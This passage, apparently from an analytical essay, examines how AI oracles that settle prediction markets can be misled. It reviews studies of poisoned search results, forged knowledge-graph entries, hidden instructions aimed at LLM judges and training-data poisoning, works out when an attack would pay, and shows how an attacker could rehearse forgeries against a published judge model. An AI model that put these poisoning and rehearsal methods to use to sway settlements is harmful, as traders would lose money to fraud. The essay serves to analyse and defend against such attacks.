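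Product recommendations seldom have one correct answer, so they only loosely resemble market settlement. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) is a closer match because it asks questions with exact answers about an invented world. Shah and Ozgur generated 15,476 articles on 77 websites and removed any question that GPT-5 could often answer without searching. They then placed one false article at the top of the first search's results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and the older GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%, although true articles were available and the models could search up to 100 times. GPT-5 hardly searched more than before, averaging 6.61 tool calls with the false article and 6.45 without it. The models also remained highly confident in their wrong answers, so an oracle that pays out when stated confidence exceeds 80% might well have paid out on them.

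The invented world makes this experiment more relevant to prediction markets, where a model may also have to judge events that its training data doesn't cover. Training can help a model reject forged evidence about familiar subjects, such as a famous company. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026), when tools returned fabricated research papers, Claude 3.5 often detected that a well-known paper was missing and relied on what it had learned in training, while GPT-4o confidently cited the fabrications. An oracle judging a vote held last Tuesday has no such training to fall back on.

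There are reasons to be cautious about the drop to 18.2%. All the models came from OpenAI, several were old even at the time, and GPT-5 got a third of the questions wrong even without the false article. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the article and 93% with it, so the questions were answerable, though the sample was small and covered only one of the four worlds. Shah and Ozgur suspect that models trust whatever comes first, but they tested only that position. Chen and colleagues varied the position and found that it made little difference. If they are right, an attacker only needs to get a false article into the packet, and shuffling the documents would do little to protect an oracle.

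### The "Oracle Poisoning" study

In the experiments so far, the model usually had access to true evidence. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model relies on a single database that someone has altered. They use "oracle" to mean any source that a program treats as true without checking, with no connection to betting.

The database is a knowledge graph, which stores items, called nodes, and the links between them. This one has about 42 million nodes and describes a large body of working software, including which functions call which others. AI agents query it to answer programmers' questions. In the main scenario, the attacker added three nodes. One described a function that cleans up users' input before it reaches a database. This is a standard protection against SQL injection, in which an intruder enters database commands through a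 form or web address. No such function existed in the real code. The model then had to answer yes or no when asked whether the software had protection against SQL injection.

Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each answered 30 times. One trial timed out, and in the other 269 the model queried the database through a tool, received the false entries and concluded that the protection was there. This count is slightly high because it includes six answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that came with caveats, which the researchers read and classed as acceptance. Without those six, the rate is 80% for that model and 100% for the rest. The tool in these trials returned a fixed response for convenience, but repeating the trials with a live poisoned database gave the same rates. In a second scenario, the false entries advertised an attacker's software package as the latest version, and this fooled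 the models in all 270 trials.

Three of the nine models were tested in most of the variations. The table gives the share of trials in which they accepted the false claim.

| Condition | Trials per model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent forgery, yes-or-no question | 30 | 100% (80% without the hedged answers) | 100% | 100% |
| Competent forgery, open-ended question | About 30 | 3.3% | 6.9% | 55.2% |
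| Forgery with a visible flaw, yes-or-no question | About 20 | 31.6% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Crude forgery, yes-or-no question | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Competent forgery, with a second source that contradicts it | 8 to 10 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The open-ended prompt was to analyse the security of the same software. Acceptance fell to between 3% and 55%, largely because the models hedged their assessments. So the perfect score came from combining a plausible forgery with a yes-or-no question.

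The quality of the forgery mattered just as much. No model accepted a function whose name contained the word "hack". Models accepted a function with a reasonable name but something wrong in the context, such as an incorrect file type, in 15% to 32% of trials, and they always accepted one with a correct name and a reference to a known security standard. When the false entries recommended code with obvious security holes, the models accepted it in at most 20% of trials. They seem to have judged whether the content looked right, since they could not check where it came from.

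Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also compared ways of delivering the data. In every trial, GPT-5.1 rejected the false entries when the researchers pasted them into the conversation as text and accepted them when a tool returned them. The researchers favour the explanation that models treat a tool's output as an observation and pasted text as somebody's claim. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rejected comparable pasted entries, which fits this explanation.

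Other results in the paper complicate this pattern. In another test with pasted text, GPT-5.1 accepted the entries in all 20 trials when the invented functions were labelled as a security test and in none when they had realistic names, the opposite of what one would expect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always accepted pasted entries, but its acceptance fell to 40% in one of the variants that used the tool format. That variant had only ten trials, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to trust tools. A safer conclusion is that small changes in format can move a model from rejecting the entries in every trial to accepting them in every trial. An oracle's builders can therefore learn little from a test unless it presents the evidence exactly as the finished system will.

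### What stopped the false entries

Telling the models to be careful did not help. The researchers strengthened the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any question, so that it told the models to verify every tool response independently and treat outside data as potentially compromised. The models mentioned these instructions in their reasoning but still accepted the false entries. The paper gives no sample sizes for this test. The result seems to conflict with the findings of Bi and colleagues, who got improvements from a cautionary prompt, and of Chen and colleagues, whose defensive prompt reduced successful attacks. But the models in those studies had other pages to consult, and a model with only one source can do little to obey an instruction to verify except refuse to answer.

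Three models did much better with an additional tool that searched the actual source code, where the invented function was missing. Acceptance of the false claim fell from 100% to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5-mini still accepted it in two of its eight valid trials. Each model had at most ten trials, and the evidence in the source code was unusually clear. Most of Gemini's responses, and half of Claude's, reported the contradiction and recommended further investigation. That is useful to a programmer, but an oracle would need a rule for what to do with the money during the investigation.

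An AI model may accept false evidence even when a second source doesn't mention it. In a follow-up, an agent could also search records of planned and completed work, and it found nothing there about the invented function. It reasoned that such records don't include every code change, and kept its conclusion. An oracle could easily reason the same way. If a forged article reports that a minister resigned at 11 p.m., the lack of other reports by midnight proves little, and a contract that settles at midnight gives other outlets no time to deny the story.

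The researchers also asked the models to reconsider their answers. When they suggested that an attacker might have planted the particular function, the three models caught the forgery in 97% to 100% of trials with the real tool, but this prompt requires knowing which function to suspect. A general request to reconsider the quality of the evidence made the models reject false data in 73% to 100% of trials, depending on the model. Each model rejected genuine data exactly as often, so this defence would only replace wrong payouts with false alarms.

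The only measure that completely removed a route of attack was giving agents read-only access to the database, a change that doesn't involve the model. The attacker could write to the database because agents connected to it through a shared login with permission to make changes. Even with read-only access, someone who controls the process that loads data into the database could still poison it. The operator of an oracle that relies on a data service could ask for the same protection, but the open web has no equivalent.

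The attacker can also alter an existing entry instead of adding a new one. When the researchers edited a genuine function's record to mark its security problem as fixed, the same three models accepted the claim in 97% to 100% of trials. Even when given both versions of the record, they treated the edit as an ordinary update. An oracle that compared two versions of the ISW map might have made the same mistake, since a map of a moving front is supposed to change.

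### What carries over to a prediction market

None of these experiments involved a prediction market, a contract or a trader with money at stake, so applying their results to AI oracles relies on an imperfect analogy.

Settlement questions are directed, such as whether the Fed raised rates before March, and the system must turn the reply into a payment. The near-total acceptance in *Oracle Poisoning* is therefore a better guide than the 3% to 55% for open-ended questions. A designer could have the model write an open-ended analysis before giving its verdict. None of these studies tested this, and the model would still have to turn the hedging that protected it into a Yes or No. An oracle that can also answer Too Early or Invalid is better protected, provided the model uses those options.

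The risk of depending on a single source also applies to contracts that name one resolution source and systems that query one data service. With only one source, a 100% acceptance rate doesn't show that the models were gullible. They had a plausible record from the database they were supposed to use and no reason to doubt it, and Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues concede that a human analyst might have made the same mistake. The fault, as in the Paris contract, was the reliance on one source, so a more capable model wouldn't necessarily help.

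The figure is a poor guide to widely reported events. A forger trying to convince an oracle that the Fed had raised rates when it hadn't would have to overcome the Fed's own announcement and hundreds of news reports. This evidence resembles the clear contradiction that cut acceptance to between 0% and 25%. Traders betting against the forger also have a reason to expose the forgery if they see it in time, but no experiment included such traders.

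Most contracts fall somewhere between one settled by a single thermometer and one on a Fed decision, and for these the best evidence comes from studies of web search. The studies suggest that a few coordinated pages can mislead many current models perhaps a third or half of the time once the models have read them, though the rate varies widely by model and subject. These rates come mostly from shopping advice. They might be lower for events, because models may check dates and facts more strictly, or higher, because the models' training data doesn't cover the event. A proper test would add planted pages to the evidence packets for past contracts and measure how often the verdict changed.

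### Hidden instructions for a model that judges

An AI oracle is also a judge, and researchers were studying attacks on AI judges before anyone proposed using them to settle markets. Companies and universities use models to grade essays, compare chatbots and review papers. Someone whose work is being graded has a motive to add a line telling the model to give full marks, and may be able to hide it from human readers. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) tested this with instructions hidden in exam files, and found that they could override models' answers to very simple multiple-choice questions, the same kind of question an oracle answers when it chooses between Yes, No and Too Early.

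Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found that attacks on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, succeeded 65.9% of the time on average, and that larger models were less vulnerable. They also found that attacks often carry over from one model to another, so a single attack could fool several of the models an oracle polls. An attack's sophistication doesn't seem to matter much. In one comparison in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, a plain instruction worked better than one of the more elaborate techniques on every model.

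The survey distinguishes attacks that put instructions in the text being judged from attacks that change the judge's own prompt, and reports a success rate about 15 percentage points higher for the second kind. Changing the prompt usually requires access to the system. On Delphi, however, the market's creator supplies the prompt and has a stake in the outcome. Traders can read the prompt before betting, so they would probably notice an outright order to answer Yes, but they might miss a subtler bias.

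The 65.9% success rate is hard to reconcile with the 0.3% that Chen and colleagues measured for instructions hidden in web pages. Some of the difference must come from the models, since Gemma-3-4B is far smaller than most of theirs, and developers have had another year to train models to ignore such text. The tasks also differ, because a grader has to read the attacker's entire essay closely, while a search agent sees one doctored page among ten. In 2024, Zou and colleagues gave two further reasons for an attacker to prefer false facts to instructions: instructions do not help a text get retrieved, and software can detect them fairly reliably.

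False evidence therefore looks more dangerous than hidden commands for an oracle that uses a recent commercial model. That may not hold for an oracle locked to an older or smaller model. Fixing the weights in advance, as Delphi does, prevents the operator from switching to a model more likely to give the verdict they want. But it also means that a long-running market can't benefit from improvements the developer makes in the meantime, and if the model is open, an attacker can use that time to practise on a copy.

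### Poisoning the model's training

Training-data poisoning changes what a model learns, before anyone asks it the question. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a behaviour, and that this number barely depended on how much other text was in the training data. Larger models are therefore not protected by training on more text, as they would be if an attacker needed to control a fixed share of it. One person could write 250 web pages, although a developer would still have to collect them for training.

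Models that reason step by step before answering give attackers another target. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) describes attacks that corrupt the intermediate steps. A corrupted step is hard to spot because normal reasoning also contains false starts and detours. As the title suggests, reasoning also makes the models harder to poison.

A single bet tied to a particular date is a poor target for training-data poisoning. The contract usually doesn't exist yet when the developer gathers the training data, so the attacker can't know its wording or which model will judge it. Her documents might not make it into the training set, and later training might weaken their effect. Even if the poisoning works, she has to wait months for the model's release and hope that someone then opens a market worth attacking.

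A hidden phrase that makes the model answer Yes would work whatever the actual outcome, but the model would still have to retrieve text containing it. An attacker who can get text retrieved could plant a false report instead, without months of preparation, so the phrase is worth preparing only if the model would reject the report.

The method would make more sense against an oracle that uses the same fixed model for a long series of similar contracts, such as daily temperature markets. The contracts' wording is predictable, so a phrase that worked once could work again the next day. But each use would add to a record of strange verdicts from packets that contained the same odd phrase.

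## When an attack would pay

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a minister resigns by Friday. On Thursday he is still in office, and Yes shares cost 5 cents. An attacker buys a million shares for $50,000 and spends another $20,000 on poisoning the oracle's inputs, perhaps by writing articles and getting a search engine to rank them. If the oracle returns Yes, she collects $1 million. If it returns No, she loses $70,000. She breaks even if the contract has a 7% chance of paying.

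In general, if she buys N shares at an average price of c dollars, spends K dollars on poisoning and has a probability p of being paid, her expected profit is pN − cN − K. She breaks even when p = c + K/N, which here is 0.05 + 0.02, or 7%. An attack loses money on average if its success rate is below the share price, so long shots are the natural targets. In the Paris temperature contract, the winning shares seem to have cost about half a cent, so an attack with almost no other costs could have broken even at about one success in 200.

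The attacker in the previous section's example succeeded in about one of every 15 attempts (6.7%). From those successes alone, she would lose about $3,300 on average. But the contract also pays if the minister really resigns. If the chance of that is 5%, as the price suggests, her total chance of being paid is just over 11% and she makes about $43,000 on average.

A trader who already holds the shares and expects to lose has an even lower threshold. She has already spent her $50,000, so spending $20,000 on poisoning is worthwhile if it raises her chance of winning by more than two percentage points. She may not have planned to cheat when she bought the shares.

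### What raises the threshold

It is generous to assume that an attacker could buy a million shares at 5 cents, because other people would have to put up $950,000 to take the other side. Contracts that attract that much money are usually about events that many journalists cover, while the obscure ones, which are easiest to poison, have fewer shares to buy. The most tempting targets are the exceptions, such as the contract on Myrnohrad, where people bet $1.3 million on what one map showed.

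The attacker's own buying also pushes the price up, and other traders may wonder what she knows. The table changes one assumption at a time, and the final row combines three of the changes. It assumes that the minister stays in office, so only a false verdict pays.

| Change to the example | Chance of a false verdict needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Poisoning costs only $1,000 | 5.1% |
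| Only 100,000 shares are available at 5 cents | 25% |
| Her buying raises the average price to 15 cents | 17% |
| Disputes overturn half of all false verdicts | 14% |
| Disputes overturn nine in ten | 70% |
| One chance in ten of a $300,000 fine | 10% |
| Average price of 15 cents, half overturned, and the fine | 40% |

Bonds do little to deter her directly. UMA's typical $750 bond is less than a tenth of a cent per share, and the proposer posts it. If the proposer is an AI oracle that she has deceived, its operator loses the bond. But the bond system also lets anyone who holds No shares dispute the answer for $750, and together these holders have $950,000 at stake. Disputes can therefore raise the threshold more than anything else in the table, if the market has a dispute layer and someone notices the error in time.

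A platform that suspects fraud might freeze the payout while it investigates. If the contract then resolves to No, the attacker loses her full $70,000. If the platform cancels the contract and refunds everyone, she loses only the $20,000 she spent on poisoning. Refunds can also create a new reason to attack. In the hackathon prototype described earlier, everyone gets their money back if the model's confidence is below 80%. A trader about to lose $50,000 there could recover it by planting enough contradictory material to push confidence below that threshold, without getting the model to return a false answer. If this costs her $20,000, it pays on average when the chance of success is above 40%.

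The fine in the table is close to the French maximum for interfering with a data system. Prison is harder to express in money and probably deters more people, but either penalty depends on finding the culprit. A public blockchain shows which wallet won but doesn't identify its owner.

Few outsiders could reach the 40% in the last row, because coordinated pages seem to mislead many models only a third or half of the time, even when the models read them. Someone who controls the contract's resolution source has a better chance.

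### Traders who moved the price of bitcoin

The best evidence that traders act on this kind of calculation comes from contracts settled without a language model. On 12 February 2026 Polymarket launched a series of contracts, one starting every five minutes, on whether bitcoin will end the five minutes at or above its opening price. Until August, each contract settled on Chainlink's price at a single instant. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examined bitcoin trading around that instant. Buying bitcoin to win a bet falls outside the definition of poisoning, but the buyer must similarly decide whether moving the settlement input is worth the cost.

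A trader who holds Up shares and is about to lose can buy bitcoin on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, in the last few seconds to push up the price. Chainlink's price combines many exchanges, but it follows Binance's closely because other traders profit from any gap between them. In the paper's model, the trader makes this push if it raises her expected payout by more than the extra she pays for the bitcoin. What she paid for her shares doesn't affect the decision, and she has no reason to push if she is already winning.

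Of 16,073 contracts up to 8 April, Dai and colleagues flagged the tenth (1,613) in which one-sided Binance trading in the last ten seconds was largest relative to earlier trading in the same five minutes. This one-sided trading averaged $1.7 million. A buyer who pushed the price with that sum would own the bitcoin afterwards and could sell it, so her cost before fees would be whatever she lost on the resale. A loss of 0.03% would be about $500.

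Pushes often coincided with upsets. When Polymarket traders gave one side at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the close, that side lost in 34.2% of the flagged contracts where the late trading went against it, compared with 1.0% of unflagged contracts. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 together made $8.2 million in the flagged contracts and close to nothing in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million, and professional market makers lost most of the rest.

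The $8.2 million is a shaky estimate of manipulators' earnings. A wallet counted as a manipulator's if it traded in at least five flagged contracts and made at least $2,000 in them overall. This rule selects winners, some of whom were probably lucky, and lucky traders, like manipulators, would have made only ordinary profits in the other contracts. The figure also leaves out Polymarket's fees and any losses the traders made on Binance.

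A change in the settlement rule provides better evidence. From 14 August the five-minute contract settled on an average price over 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds counted for only a sixth as much. The share of contracts with a push big enough to be flagged fell from 10.3% to 6.2%. Late trading had been much heavier in contracts whose outcome was still open, but this difference disappeared after the change. A group of 921 wallets, selected by the same method from the 79 days before the change, made $7.4 million in flagged contracts over that period and $8,000 in 79 days under the new rule. Past winners usually make less later because some of their earlier profit was luck, but that doesn't explain why people stopped trading so heavily in the final seconds once it no longer paid.

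Market makers apparently saw the danger. In contracts that were still close to even, the number of Polymarket shares on offer near the current price fell towards the end to about 64% below what the pattern in other contracts would predict. If market makers came to expect the poisoning of AI oracles, an attacker could likewise find few shares for sale when she wanted to buy.

A longer contract also discouraged traders from pushing the price. Late trading rose by about 7% when the fifteen-minute version launched, compared with 50% for the five-minute one, because the price had more time to move too far for a single push to change the outcome. Extra time helps less against planted text, because it may bring more genuine reports but also gives a forger longer to get pages ranked. Requiring a map or web page to show the same thing for several days would work roughly like averaging a price. It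 would have defeated the edit to the Myrnohrad map, but it might not stop a planted article, which can stay online for months.

### Hall's case for a fixed judge

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* that a language model would be harder to manipulate than the systems now in use. He works with the research lab of a16z, the investment firm that backs Gensyn, and advises technology companies and blockchain protocols. Under his proposal, the creator of a market records the exact model version and prompt on a blockchain before trading starts, and traders can see which sources the model will consult. After the event, that model's answer to the prompt decides who gets paid.

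This would help with some honest disputes. Hall's opening example is the Venezuelan presidential election, on which people had traded more than $6 million. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, and traders disagreed about whether official information or credible reporting should count. With a fixed prompt, traders could at least have tried the question on the model before betting.

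Hall's case against manipulation starts by claiming that nobody can edit the judge, because its weights are fixed. This is right for an open model, since anyone can compare the file with a fingerprint stored on the blockchain. For a commercial model, the blockchain would hold only the name of a version, and traders would have to trust the company to run that version and keep it available until the contract settles. Hall also infers that fixed weights make the outputs hard to change, which doesn't follow. In the *Oracle Poisoning* experiments, three false database entries were enough to change the answer while the weights stayed the same.

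Hall's next premise, that a model can't be bribed, is true, but an attacker can bribe the people who write its sources. Buying a token vote requires enough tokens to win it, whereas changing a web page may require bribing only one person who can edit it.

Hall adds that traders can inspect the whole arrangement and stay away if they dislike it. They can also allow for a model's known quirks in the price, so the model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." This argument works well for unintended errors. If a model tends to return No when the evidence is ambiguous, Yes shares get cheaper and nobody is cheated. A planned attack is different, because only the attacker knows which contract it will hit. Other traders could protect themselves only by paying less for every contract that might be a target. The bitcoin contracts suggest that many wouldn't do even that. Ordinary traders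 lost millions on them, even though anyone could find out that the contracts settled on the price at one instant.

The weakest premise is Hall's claim that corrupting the model's sources or its training data is "costly and uncertain" compared with bribing an oracle or editing a map. He has a good case on training data, for the reasons given in the previous section. But a map is itself a source, and the edited map of Ukraine is one of his own examples of a failed resolution. He gives no figures for the cost of either kind of attack.

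Hall concedes that if the prompt names particular news sources, people could try to plant stories in them, which would be expensive at major outlets but perhaps feasible at smaller ones. He recommends prompts that draw on diverse, redundant sources. This makes sense if different people control the sources, but Chen and colleagues found that three pages that only seemed independent misled models more often than a single page. A small site can be very cheap to influence if it accepts paid articles or prints press releases unchecked.

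He also suggests trying AI judges on low-stakes contracts first, to build a track record. Such trials would reveal misread articles and badly worded prompts, but they would be a poor test of resistance to attacks, because nobody spends $20,000 on poisoning to win $1,000. A judge could have an excellent record on small contracts before its first serious attack, on a large one. Platforms could learn more from the trials by paying people to attack the judge.

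Hall says only that people would have to decide how to handle an obviously wrong answer from a model. If those people can reverse a payout, traders once again have someone to lobby or bribe, but if they can't, a successful attacker keeps the money.

### Practising on the published judge

Publishing the model and the prompt also lets an attacker rehearse, a problem Hall doesn't discuss. The attacker can build a fake evidence packet, run the same model with the same prompt, and rewrite her article until the verdict changes. With an open model, she can do this thousands of times on her own machine without anyone knowing. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found that small changes in format could turn constant rejection into constant acceptance. An attacker who had to guess the format might therefore practise with the wrong one, but a full specification removes the need to guess.

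Rehearsal also lowers her average costs, because she can wait to buy shares until a text has fooled her copy of the judge. Suppose again that preparing an attack costs $20,000 and the shares cost $50,000. One preparation in 20 fools the copy, and a text that fools the copy also fools the real oracle four times out of five. If she bought the shares without rehearsing, she would succeed 4% of the time and lose $30,000 on average. If she buys only after a successful rehearsal, she makes $17,500 on average, because 19 times out of 20 she doesn't buy the shares.

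Even after rehearsing, the attacker can't be sure which pages the search will return on the day, and a genuine report may appear that contradicts hers. The same model can also give different answers to the same packet. These obstacles are weaker if the prompt names one page and she controls it.

Honest traders can run the same tests, and a platform could reward them for reporting weaknesses. But in the resignation example, someone who stays quiet about a weakness could make $930,000, so the rewards might have to be large. Keeping the prompt secret would make rehearsal harder, but traders would have to trust the operator again. Maloyan and Namiot's results also suggest that an attack developed on one model often works on another. As a compromise, the platform could publish a list of models and pick one at random after trading closes. Traders would still know the rules, and an attacker would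 have to fool most of the models to be confident of winning.

### Traders who supply the evidence

Hall and most other designers have the oracle find the evidence. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026), a paper from researchers at Gensyn, Harvard and the University of Tokyo, proposes that traders submit it. The market pays them for good evidence as well as good forecasts, and it pays more for evidence when traders are less certain of the outcome. If no outside event will settle the question, the submitted evidence settles it. The paper's main example is a market on which of several language models is best at a task, where each item of evidence is a test question with its answer.

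Once the market has collected a set number of items, K, it works out the share θ that supports each outcome. It then draws the winner at random, with each outcome's chance proportional to exp(θ/τ). A low temperature τ makes the draw follow the evidence closely, while a high one makes the outcomes closer to equally likely.

A trader might try to influence the draw by holding back items that hurt her bet. Hossain and colleagues prove that if she has m items, withholding some of them can change her estimates of the outcomes' chances by a total of at most m/(τK) across all outcomes. With five items out of 100 and τ = 1, the limit is 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points for each side of a Yes-or-No question.

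This protection makes the draw less reliable. At τ = 1, if all 100 items supported Yes, the draw would still pick No 27% of the time. At τ = 0.1 it would almost always pick Yes, but the limit on one trader's influence would be ten times looser. The paper acknowledges that the draw becomes less decisive and points out that whoever set up the market can look at the evidence directly, but that is little help to a trader whose payment depends on the draw.

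The proof covers withholding evidence but assumes that nobody fabricates it. The design relies on a language model to catch fakes, and traders can put up money to dispute its decisions. The design therefore depends on an AI judge that can resist poisoned inputs, which is the problem a defence would have to solve. Someone who got a fake past that judge could be paid twice, for the evidence and on her bet.

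The same arithmetic would limit a forger who supplied five of the 100 items, so capping each trader's share of the evidence could help. But a forger can make as many items as she likes and submit them from many wallets. Dai and colleagues had to count each wallet as a separate trader because they couldn't tell when one person owned several, and a market that tried to enforce a cap would have the same problem.

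## What a vote among several models can correct

A designer who fears that an attacker will fool a single judge model with a text can use an ensemble, which is a group of models that answer the same question. A program combines their answers into one verdict, usually by majority. If three models from different companies read the evidence on the minister's resignation, an attacker has to fool two of them with a forged article.

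The argument for taking a majority vote among several models assumes that each model is right more often than not, that one model's error makes the others no more or less likely to be wrong, and that an attack reaches only a minority of them. Under the first two assumptions, a majority vote of equally accurate models is more accurate than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. The Marquis de Condorcet proved this for juries in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, such results are the technical core of the argument that democracies tend to reach correct decisions.

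### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose each of three models is right with probability p. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any of the three could be the one that errs. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

If three models are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 91% of the time, which roughly halves the error rate. The extra models cost very little. Kota puts the price of a resolution by UMA's truth bot at about half a cent.

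The same formula applies to an attack. If a forged text causes each of three models to answer wrongly with probability a, independently of the others, the majority answer is wrong with probability 3a² − 2a³.

| Chance of fooling each model | Majority of three fooled | Majority of five fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

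A vote lowers the attacker's chance of success if the text fools each model less than half the time, and raises it if the text fools each model more often than that. Adding models strengthens either effect. If coordinated pages fool each model a third of the time, the lower end of the earlier estimate, a vote among three models cuts the attacker's chance to 26%. If they fool each model half the time, the upper end, the vote makes no difference.

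Voting also does not keep a forged page out of the packet. The attacker in the earlier example, who succeeded once in 15 attempts against a single model, would succeed about once in 19 against three independent models reading the same packet. If she controls the resolution source and fools each model 30% of the time, her chance of winning the vote is 22%, still three times the 7% she needed to break even on the minister's resignation.

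These figures all assume independence, which experiments can check.

### Kota's test on Kalshi questions

Kota compared single models with ensembles on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, using only markets that closed in May 2025 or later to reduce the chance that the models had seen the answers in training. The three models were DeepSeek-V3, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and a model from OpenAI. Each received the same evidence packet and answered Yes or No with a stated confidence, and Kota scored the answers against Kalshi's resolutions. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages.

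| Method | Accuracy | Correct out of 1,189 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model alone | 82.34% | 979 |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.42% | 980 |
| Llama alone | 81.24% | 966 |
| Majority vote | 82.93% | 986 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% | 992 |
| Debate, then a vote | 76.11% | 905 |

The majority vote gave six more correct verdicts than DeepSeek alone, but would have given over 100 more if the models' errors had been independent. Weighting the votes by confidence changed eight verdicts, seven of them for the better, which could easily be chance.

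The models tended to be wrong on the same questions. The correlation between two models' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, ranged from 0.53 for OpenAI's model and Llama to 0.69 for DeepSeek and Llama. Llama was wrong on 19% of all questions, but on 77% of the questions DeepSeek got wrong.

Independent models with these error rates would all have been wrong together on about seven questions. These models were all wrong on 114, and no way of counting the votes could have corrected those. The models split on another 211 questions. The majority was right on 122 of these, and on the other 89 it overruled the only model with the correct answer. The majority seems to have overruled a correct model in this way on the election questions, where the best single model scored 95.0% and the weighted vote 91.3%. On politics, though, the vote beat the best single model by 3.2 points.

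The test has weaknesses. It comes from a single-author thesis, and Kota calls one of the models GPT-5 Nano in the text but GPT-4o, a different and older model, in the results tables. Kota also describes the gain over DeepSeek, the best single model, as statistically significant, but the tests in the thesis compare the ensemble methods only with each other. The 1,189 questions come from only 703 markets, because Kalshi splits some markets into several questions, such as one for each company that might go public. A lead of six or even twelve answers is therefore weak evidence that voting helped. The evidence that the models' errors overlap is much stronger, because 114 is so far from seven.

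### Why the models fail together

One Kalshi contract was about whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but Kota's search returned ten articles about the season's hosts, none of which mentioned him. All three models answered No. That was a reasonable answer given those articles, and a fourth model with the same articles would probably have agreed.

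In other cases the models had the evidence but misread it in the same way. One contract was on whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The articles implied cuts of roughly $825 billion, but none stated that a bill had become law. All three models answered No because of this gap, but Kalshi had resolved the contract Yes. Requiring explicit confirmation might protect an oracle from an attacker who plants only hints, but a forger could supply that confirmation in one sentence.

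Condorcet's classical jury theorem assumes that each vote depends directly on the truth. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) instead assume that the truth affects the shared evidence and that votes depend only on that evidence. They prove that as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1.

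Suppose the packet points to the wrong answer one time in ten, and each model independently reads it correctly 90% of the time. A single model is then right 82% of the time, including the few times it misreads a misleading packet and happens to get the right answer. A majority vote of three models is right 88% of the time. Adding more models cannot raise this above 90%. Kota's majority reached only 83%, which suggests that the models' misreadings also overlapped, as they did on Medicaid.

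If an attacker has made the packet misleading, accurate reading helps the attacker. Each model in this example would reach the false verdict 90% of the time, and the majority would do so 97% of the time. Dietrich and List also show that for some standards of proof, no jury is large enough to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Likewise, if packets mislead more than 1% of the time, an oracle's operator could not reach 99% certainty by adding models.

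Models also make the same mistakes on exams, where no search engine selects the evidence. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer did not always win the vote. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Comparing the vote with the best single model slightly favours the single model, because it was identified as the best only after the exam was marked. However, an operator with a record of past contracts could make a good guess at which model is best.

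Choosing models from different companies should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models are more likely to agree on a wrong answer if they share a developer or an underlying architecture, or are similar in size. In one extreme case, two of Meta's models gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, whereas random guesses would have matched a third of the time. But more accurate models also agreed more on their errors. If that trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a vote will correct a smaller share of them.

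Each question on these exams had several wrong options, so two models could both be wrong and still disagree. On a Yes-or-No contract, two wrong models always agree, and in a vote among three they decide the verdict. An operator choosing an ensemble should therefore count joint errors on past contracts, however different the models look. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times, then compares each answer from one model with each answer from the other. This separates mistakes that two models reliably share from those that coincided by chance in a single run.

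### A vote on poisoned documents

Kota planted no false evidence, but acknowledges that a poisoned source in a shared packet would reach every model. The assumption that an attack reaches only a minority of models therefore fails when they share a packet. The attacker needs to forge only one page, because the oracle's own software delivers her text to all three models, though some may still reject it.

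No one appears to have published a test of a multi-model prediction-market oracle with poisoned inputs. Kota proposes one that adds forgeries to the packets at different rates. The software for the thesis stores each packet, so the test should be fairly simple to run.

In the closest existing experiment, *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude, Mistral Small and a small version of Llama 3.2 on 100 trivia questions, such as which ocean the Titanic sank in. All three models read the same five documents, and the system accepted an answer if two of them agreed. The researchers replaced some of the documents with false ones from the *PoisonedRAG* experiments. In the table, agreement is the share of the three models that gave the most common answer, averaged over the questions.

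| Forged documents out of five | Attacker's answer wins | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

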